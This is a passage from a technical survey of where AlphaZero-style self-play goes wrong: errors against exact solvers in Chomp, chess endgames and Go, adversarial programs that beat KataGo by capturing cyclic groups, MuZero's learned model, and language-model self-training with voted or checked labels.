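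This may explain why a better policy did not always reduce the count. On 9×10 Chomp, the count was 15 of 487 for plain AlphaZero and 149 of 1,065 for AZAL. In its 26 imperfect games, AZAL usually played the first dozen moves correctly before making a mistake. By then the opponent had faced about six lost positions. Six positions in each of 26 games would give 156, close to the observed 149. Plain AlphaZero made its mistakes near the start, so there were fewer earlier positions to mislabel. On 10×11 Chomp, where AZAL made no mistakes, the count was zero.

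These counts come from evaluation games. Self-play training adds noise and random moves, so its rate of wrong labels could differ. The contradiction does occur in these games, but Kong and colleagues did not correct the labels and retrain to measure how much harm it does.

Each Chomp system trained on only 7,000 games and each Connect Four system on 14,000, whereas AlphaGo Zero used millions. Kong and colleagues used one search budget and tested only the final network from each of three runs, so they can't establish whether deeper search, more training or an earlier network would have closed the gap. They also did not vary the weight λ or the architecture, or compare AZAL with methods that restart games from varied positions.

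Other results show that 78.5% is not the limit of AlphaZero-style training in Connect Four. According to *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a complete AlphaZero system in three hours on consumer hardware, and that system beat the same perfect solver in seven of eight games when it moved first. The first player in Connect Four wins with correct play, so beating a perfect opponent requires never making a move that gives up the win. Eight games is a small sample, and the games may have followed similar lines. A course project's website, *AlphaZero*, reports a score of 50% against a perfect solver after training on one consumer graphics card, which is the maximum if the players take turns moving first.

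*Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero* found that a good setting for the root noise improves Connect Four play considerably. Small differences in configuration could therefore account for much of the variation between projects. All these match results come from games played from the opening, so a program could achieve them and still misplay positions it avoids.

### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tablebases

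Chess as a whole has no oracle, but tablebases give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake only when a move changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They compared an early network with a strong one from the same training run. These are the combined error rates for the 20.6 million four-piece positions:

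| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network made 47,581 mistakes alone and 714 with search, a reduction of about 98%. In three-piece endgames, search eliminated all the mistakes. Raising the search budget to 800 and 1,600 simulations generally reduced errors further.

Errors were more common in rarer kinds of position. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the strong network without search chose a losing move in 2% of those. It also made more errors at distances from mate that were rare in the tablebase. This pattern is consistent with the network learning less from rare examples, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in the training games, so they did not test that explanation directly.

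The remaining mistakes depended mainly on the value network. In one position, the policy network gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws, but the value network scored the winning move at 0.35 and the drawing move at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move within a few simulations.

In another position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy network gave the pawn move a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, but the value network rated the position after the king move higher, at 0.15 against 0.11. With 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, the search chose the king move. It needed about 2,200 simulations to reach the depth that confirmed the win, and it played the pawn move from 2,700. If this position came up in training with AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, the policy target would favour the drawing move and train the network away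 from the winning one.

Search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the mistake in a third position, because both the policy and the value network favored the wrong move. Haque and colleagues found that deep search eventually corrected the mistakes they examined further, but they examined only a few, all in very simple endgames. Husna and Müller note that some five-piece endgames are still far too hard for the strongest Leela network, even with deep search.

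With more pieces on the board, the search can take much longer to find a short forced win. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which a rook move forces checkmate in five. Leela's policy network gave that move a prior of 16.5%, yet the search had not found the mate after more than a million simulations. With that prior, the rook move must have received many visits, so the search probably neglected a necessary later move. A conventional alpha-beta search would usually find such a mate almost at once.

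### KataGo against an exact Go endgame solver

Late in a game of Go, safe stones can divide the board into separate regions. An exact solver can analyse each region alone and combine the results, much as Grundy numbers combine separate piles. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest loss of points changes the winner.

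The tests also included a version of these problems with the regions clearly separated, and two sets of easier positions. One set came from playing out nine of the problems perfectly, and the other from parts of a single problem. The table gives the strong network's average over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Correct, network alone | Correct, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
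| Separated regions | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The original problems usually have one or two winning moves, while many of the easier positions have between 4 and 10. The score therefore depends as much on the choice of test positions as on the network. In full games against the solver, KataGo, using 500 visits per move, kept the win from 90.8% of the positions taken from perfect play.

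Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. A weak network improved steadily and reached about 60% on the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With only 22 problems in each hard set, a few changed answers can move the success rate by ten points or more, so the size of the decline is uncertain. On some individual problems, however, more search led to a worse move.

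In a modified version of problem C.11, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits, but with more search it lowered its estimate of that move and switched to a losing one. It gave the losing moves a high chance of winning throughout, so the extra visits did not help it distinguish good moves from bad. In problem C.3, KataGo put its chance of winning below 40% after every move, including the only winning one. That move's share of visits rose for a while and then fell, and after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search went to a losing move.

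Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory whose values are nearly equal. The network has not learned which corridor is worth slightly more, and often ranks a simple capture above a move that is worth slightly more. Some of the problems take dozens of moves to solve, so even a large search may keep averaging estimates that contain the same small error.

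## Ladders and cyclic groups: weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

No exact solver exists for full 19×19 Go, but a beginner can work out the answers to some positions. Researchers have used such positions to expose mistakes in programs that beat every professional. The best-studied examples are ladders, which are long forced chases, and cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a large loop.

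### Liberties, ladders and loops

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

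A ladder starts when the attacker puts a group in atari and the defender adds a stone to escape. The group now has two liberties, but the attacker fills one of them, which puts the group in atari again, and the defender has to extend again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board and can last for dozens of moves. If it reaches the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. If it first runs into another stone of the defender's colour, the group connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a trail of weak stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide whether a ladder works. Beginners learn to check this quickly, because each side has only one sensible move at each step.

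A cyclic group is a chain of stones that forms a loop around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture the whole chain under the usual rule, by filling every liberty inside and outside the loop.

### Ladders in ELF OpenGo

Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and tested ELF OpenGo's networks on them throughout training. The program's skill at ladders fluctuated considerably. It generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each cut, and then recovered. Even late in training, the program made mistakes with its usual 1,600 simulations per move. Raising the number of simulations to 6,400 generally helped but did not eliminate the mistakes.

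These mistakes also matter in real games. When an early version of the program played top professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep the advantage and lost all 20 games, so the problem did not show in the match score.

A ladder hardly branches, but it is still hard for a search guided by a network. The search has to follow one line to its end, and the network evaluates every position on the way. If the network misjudges the positions halfway along, the search moves its visits to other lines before reaching the stone that decides the result.

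Tian and colleagues suspect that the architecture is the cause. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and its close neighbours. Information needs many layers to cross the board, and Tian and colleagues think such networks memorise particular ladders.

A later experiment supports the idea that architecture matters. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other included three transformer blocks, which let each point on the board use information directly from every other point. They then froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender in a ladder escapes. On 166,500 test positions, the convolutional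 network was right 59% of the time and the mixed one 80%. Half of the ladders in the dataset worked, but undecided answers counted as wrong, so comparing 59% with the 50% expected from guessing somewhat understates the convolutional network's performance.

KataGo avoids most of the difficulty because its programmer gave the network an extra input that marks stones a ladder can capture. This solution depends on a person already knowing about the weakness. Nobody had added a similar input for cyclic groups.

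### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for its weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo whose network was fixed, and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn.

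Wang and colleagues also changed the adversary's search. The adversary drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, rather than predicting them with its own network as a self-play program would. It could therefore find traps that KataGo would fall into but a sensible player would avoid. They allowed the adversary to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to inspect the network's parameters.

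The adversary began with a small, random network, which would have lost almost every game against the strongest KataGo. So it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games.

The first weakness it found involved passing, not loops. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, an area with enemy stones still in it does not count as territory. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed instead of removing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points.

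This passing attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, but it stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked it with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place and gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. The new adversary learned to capture cyclic groups. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the rule but without search, and 973 of 1,000 against KataGo without the rule but with 4,096 visits per move.

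| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with about 128 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

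The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where its rating settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary thus loses to beginners but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so non-transitivity persists even at the highest level of play, at least when one player has trained specifically to beat another.

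### How the trap works

In a typical game, the adversary's opening moves are so bad that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary builds a small group in KataGo's area that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a loop. The adversary encloses the loop from the outside over more than 100 moves.

KataGo could still save the cyclic group late in the game with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the last chance came at move 189. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

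Because the plan is simple, people can copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough to make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

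Other programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. These rates are low, but hardly any human could win even one such game, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. In an online discussion of the attack, Wu reported checking test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo and finding that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups.

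### What more search achieves

Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. More search therefore helps, as the falling win rates in the table also suggest.

However, the adversary adapted to deeper search. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it. When a more fully trained adversary played KataGo with 10 million visits, the gap was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search with 1 billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

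The network rates the loop as safe in nearly every position before the capture, so averaging these ratings does not remove the error, and the search is unlikely to examine a move that would save the loop.

### Why the network misjudges loops

Large cyclic groups are rare. Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting loops that are already safe for other reasons. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. By that estimate, at most about 57,000 would have contained such a loop, and probably far fewer.

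Self-play can also produce few of the games that would correct this error. If the network rates the loop as safe, the opponent, which uses the same network, is unlikely to play the dozens of moves needed to surround it, so few games end with the loop's capture.

Wu's explanation for the mistake itself is that a convolutional network might count liberties by passing a running total along a chain. Each point would add its own liberties to the total from the neighbour on one side and pass the result to the neighbour on the other. If a chain with two ends has four liberties, the count reaches 4 at the far end and stops. If the chain forms a loop, the count can keep going around it and reach 8 after two laps. A group close to capture can then appear to have plenty of liberties.

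A correct method would have to track which liberties the count already includes. This is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, and Wu argues that training does little to favour it when the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and they appear in almost every game.

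Wu was over 70% confident that this account is broadly right, or at least that convolution and scarce data together are the main cause of the problem. His best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the loop but keep the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The change barely affected the score and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

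These edits show that the loop itself causes the error, but not that the network is counting liberties. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu described another shortcut that would fail in the same positions. Players usually treat an eye as false, meaning that it will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal corners. In a loop, an eye that fails this test can be real. One such shape, called the two-headed dragon, also confuses people at first. A network that relied on this rule would also go wrong only when the stones form a loop. Wu said that nobody is entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

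The role of convolution is easier to test, because researchers can replace it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional backbone. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The adversary trained on KataGo, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

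The remaining cause they suspect is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. Yet the experiment by Ju and colleagues makes it hard to blame self-play alone. Their 19×19 networks learned from human games, and the adversary still beat the purely convolutional one 70% of the time from 24 openings that already contained a loop. Some of those losses may reflect general weakness, since the network was much smaller than KataGo's.

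The network with transformer blocks lost only 24% of its games from the same openings, so architecture seems to affect how serious the problem is, even if it isn't the cause. But Ju and colleagues tested this network only against the existing adversary, not against a new one trained to beat it. The vision transformer also looked fairly safe, losing 2.5% of its games, until Tseng and colleagues let the adversary adapt to it.

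Rarity is the explanation that best fits all of these results. Large loops are scarce in both human games and self-play, and programs trained on either misjudge them. If rarity is the cause, adding examples to the training data should help.

### Adding loops to the training games

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, many of them taken from the adversary's games. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in the network's move probabilities and values for many of these positions, and the predictions were still improving. He took this as further evidence that cyclic groups had been much rarer than that in ordinary self-play.

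By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network when that network used 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing loops, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked later versions of KataGo. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training data. Tseng and colleagues then produced an adversary that builds a larger, more elongated loop. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

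They also found a weakness that doesn't involve loops, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to take one stone back in the same place. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. This attack worked well at 512 visits but poorly against deeper search.

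### Repeated adversarial training

Adding positions by hand protects mainly against attacks that someone has already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in ordinary self-play, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.

With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training window long enough to hold games from every previous round. Forgetting therefore cannot explain why the ninth adversary won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, using a loop with a very small group inside it. The loops from different rounds look to a person like minor variations of one trick, but learning to defend against some did not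 protect KataGo against the others.

An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds also learned to capture loops, using less than 5% of the computation needed to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the repeated training had made KataGo harder to beat.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
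|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

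Each defence in the table failed against an opponent that could train against the finished program. Real opponents often lack that advantage, but Pelrine could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. The rows do not rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search.

Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully resistant if it could train against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require finding them with much less computation.

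### Cases fixed and cases left

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", since nobody knows how to make a network reliable in every such position.

Training a network to handle cyclic groups is difficult because there are so many cases. When two groups race to capture each other, the result depends on how many liberties each has, which liberties they share, and the size of their eyes. Some races involve three or four groups, or a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. Each of these details can combine with loops of different sizes, so even a large set of examples leaves some combinations out. Wu notes that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network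 seems to need examples of most of the variations and can still fail on a rare one.

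## Loops in which the rules or the judge are learned

When the adversary captured a loop of KataGo's stones, the stones were removed and the winner was determined under the rules of Go, whatever KataGo's network had predicted. AlphaZero-style programs use exact rules both in the search and to score the finished game. MuZero replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model. Some systems that train language models replace exact scoring with a vote among the model's own answers. Each change removes a source of information that the system's own mistakes could not affect.

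### MuZero's three functions

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, three learned functions do this work:

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the Go board, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
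- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns (p, v), as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

The search calls h once, at the root, and then g and f once per simulation. MuZero gets the list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can place a stone on an occupied point or play on after the game has ended. MuZero relies on the policy network to learn to give impossible moves a low prior, because such moves never occur in the training games. Training also teaches the network to keep predicting the same value after the game ends.

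Training takes a stretch of a stored game, computes the hidden state of its first position, and applies g to the next five moves that were actually played. The loss compares the predictions at each step with the record:

l = Σ_k [ l_r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l_v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l_p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here k runs from 0 to 5, u is the observed reward, z is the value target and π is the search's visit shares. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari video games, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate from a few steps later. The hidden state has to lead to the right predictions, but it doesn't have to resemble the board.

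MuZero still plays its games in the real environment, so a line that wins only in the model will fail when MuZero plays it, and training can correct the error. But the model learns only from moves that were played. AlphaZero may misjudge the position after a queen sacrifice, but its search reaches the right position. If MuZero never plays the sacrifice, its model may also be wrong about what the sacrifice leads to.

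MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, as AlphaZero does, even with 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which the paper tentatively attributes to a less accurate model.

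### Model errors away from the training policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 agents on Breakout and two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true rewards. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, predictions were nearly exact one step ahead but got worse with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covers.

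They then ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. Planning is meant to find those policies, but a deeper search doesn't help if the model rates them as poor.

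To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. When they also gave every action the same prior, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than planning with the true rules. When they restored the learned priors, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

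In MuZero, the priors therefore also keep the search on lines that resemble the training data, where the model is more accurate. This makes some of AlphaZero's remedies for neglected moves less effective. Giving an unlikely move more simulations is useful when the rules are exact, but in MuZero those simulations rely on the model where it has had the least training. The system has to play the move in a real game to observe its actual result.

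Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable picture of board games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into boards or screens. The reconstructions got blurrier with depth, but less so in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) than in three Atari games. Gomoku searches included impossible moves and positions beyond the end of the game, but the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

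Guei and colleagues found that averaging values from several depths reduced the error considerably in Go, but not in Pong, where the errors were consistently in one direction. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. Errors were also larger on positions from the start of training than on recent ones, so a model can be unreliable even on positions from its own earlier games.

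### Playing bad moves to improve the model

Go-Exploit can start a game from any position in its archive because it has the rules. Without them, MuZero has to reach unusual positions by playing to them. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) tested a way to do this in tic-tac-toe. Each training game begins with moves drawn from a much flatter version of the search's policy, then switches to normal play at a random point.

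Positions after the switch get the game result as their value target. Positions before it keep the network's existing estimate, so the deliberately bad moves don't distort their values. When Unverzagt used the search's value for those earlier positions instead, the errors compounded towards the start of the game.

He tested each network once with search and once without, and counted wrong decisions in every position where the choice matters. The average over ten networks was 340 wrong decisions with ordinary training and 0.8 with the added exploration.

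His breakdown for one network trained without exploration shows where search helped:

| Positions | Wrong decisions, network alone | Wrong decisions, with search |
|---|---|---|
| On a path of perfect play | 35 | 25 |
| All positions | 201 | 210 |

Search corrected some mistakes in positions that good players reach, but slightly increased the total number of mistakes. This result comes from only one network, though it is what we would expect if the model and values are poor in positions that self-play avoids. Tic-tac-toe is also small enough for random moves to reach every position. Unverzagt thinks random deviations are unlikely to produce positions like those in which the adversary beat KataGo.

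### Three judges for language models

A language model can train in a similar loop by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that score well. An answer to a mathematics problem doesn't come with a score the way a finished game of Go does, so the system needs a judge to score it.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is the closest of these systems to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A language model translates about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into formal statements. A network then proposes proof steps, and a tree search looks for a combination that proves or disproves each statement. Training rewards proofs that Lean accepts. The network can be wrong about which steps look promising, but Lean still rejects faulty proofs.

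*Absolute Zero* (2025) starts with a pretrained language model and a Python interpreter but no training problems. The same model proposes and solves coding tasks. In some tasks it must predict a program's output, in others find an input that would produce a given output, and in others write a program that fits a set of examples. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment validates each proposed task and supplies a correct solution. The model earns rewards for the quality of its tasks and the accuracy of its answers.

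Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the external judge. Their system starts with two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write questions that the Solver finds difficult. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. In training, the Solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

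Suppose the Solver gives the same wrong answer five times, the right answer three times and other answers twice. The question passes the filter with the wrong answer as its label, and training makes that answer more common. If the Solver later gives it eight times out of ten, the filter discards the question as too easy, and training on it stops before the mistake is corrected.

### R-Zero's labels and scores over time

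Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated its answers as correct. They also measured label accuracy with Gemini and compared R-Zero with a version in which one model played both roles. The scores below are averages on mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.57 before training.

| Iteration | Correct labels, by GPT-4o | Correct labels, by Gemini | Score | Correct labels, one model | Score, one model |
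|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

The two reference models give different estimates of the labels' accuracy, but by either measure it fell steadily. Some of this fall results from the design, since the Challenger keeps searching for questions on which the Solver is uncertain. A Solver from the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly but only 47% of the third iteration's.

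The score kept rising for three iterations despite the bad labels, probably because a vote was still better than a single answer. On the first set of questions, the untrained model was right 48% of the time, while the labels were right 79% of the time. Like AlphaZero's search, the vote provides a target that is better than the network's own output. But the vote draws only on the Solver's answers, and no finished game corrects it later.

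Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline after the third iteration. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration, when Gemini judged 70.6% of its labels correct, whereas the larger model was still improving when its figure was 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may itself cause a collapse.

*R-Diverse* points to repetition as another cause. R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to the same kinds of question in later iterations, which resembles the strategy cycles in board games. Questions can also look different but follow the same underlying pattern.

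A system trained on voted labels can score higher on benchmarks than one trained with an exact check. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero had a higher average mathematics score than Absolute Zero with all four base models. But Absolute Zero trains on code, so the comparison also depends on how well coding practice carries over to mathematics.

### Collapse and continued gains in 2026

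*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two checks that Absolute Zero combines. The first is a gate that admits a program to the training data only if it runs and prints the same output twice. The second is the reward for answering correctly. In some runs, the researchers replaced this with a reward for agreement, so an answer shared by k of 16 attempts earned k/16, whether or not it was correct.

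They tested each combination on Python programs and on a small artificial language whose programs always produce one definite integer. The ranges cover different ways of rewarding the model for proposing tasks.

| Gate | Reward for answers | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
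| Off | True output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With agreement as the reward and no gate, the Python model reached almost complete agreement on wrong answers within about 200 steps. All 16 attempts at a question then earned the full reward, so the training method, which compares attempts at the same question, had no differences left to learn from.

Rewarding true outputs wasn't enough for the Python model either. Without the gate, it proposed programs whose output could vary from run to run, for example because Python ordered a set differently, so a correct prediction could fail to match the recorded output.

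Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data limits stability more than the reward does. The Python results support this, but in the artificial language, when every task had one definite answer, rewarding true outputs prevented collapse without a gate, although the model hardly improved. The gate is also an exact check that depends on running code, so the stable runs with agreement rewards still had outside information. The gate guaranteed that each question had an answer, even though the reward didn't depend on what that answer was.

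The collapse was faster when the task proposer had access to true outputs while the solver learned from agreement. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to agree. In another test, when they let 5% of the failed programs through the gate, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Benchmark scores were slower to reveal the problem. Accuracy on separate output-prediction tests showed a collapse only at 40%, and an average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting level for even longer.

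Other systems have kept improving. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, which starts with some labelled problems and labels others itself. Its labels became more accurate from one iteration to the next, unlike R-Zero's. One likely reason is that EasyRL draws on an existing pool of problems and has no Challenger making the questions harder. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models on images and text without external data. Its average accuracy was still rising at the fifth iteration, when it reached 56.6%. R-Zero peaked two iterations earlier, but MM-Zero's run was too short to rule out a later decline.

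A compromise is to give the loop a few reliable examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the Challenger human-written examples and trains the Solver on a mix of human and generated tasks. The examples give the Challenger a fixed reference, but they can't be used to verify the answers to its new questions.

### What an exact checker leaves open

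A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a holds for ordinary integers, but it becomes false in a translation that uses natural numbers. A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. AlphaProof could then find a valid proof that doesn't answer the original question.

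A proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct example of formal reasoning, so it does less damage in training than a wrong label. But too many faulty statements waste the search budget and reward the system for exploiting translation errors. The risk is greater when someone wants to use the result. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, people translated the problems by hand.

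A checker also can't reward a proof that the system never finds. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, 1,000 independent attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. The network then gets no evidence that the approach works, as with AlphaZero's unplayed queen sacrifice.

Running code gives a narrower guarantee than a proof. It can confirm the output for a particular input, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an untested input.

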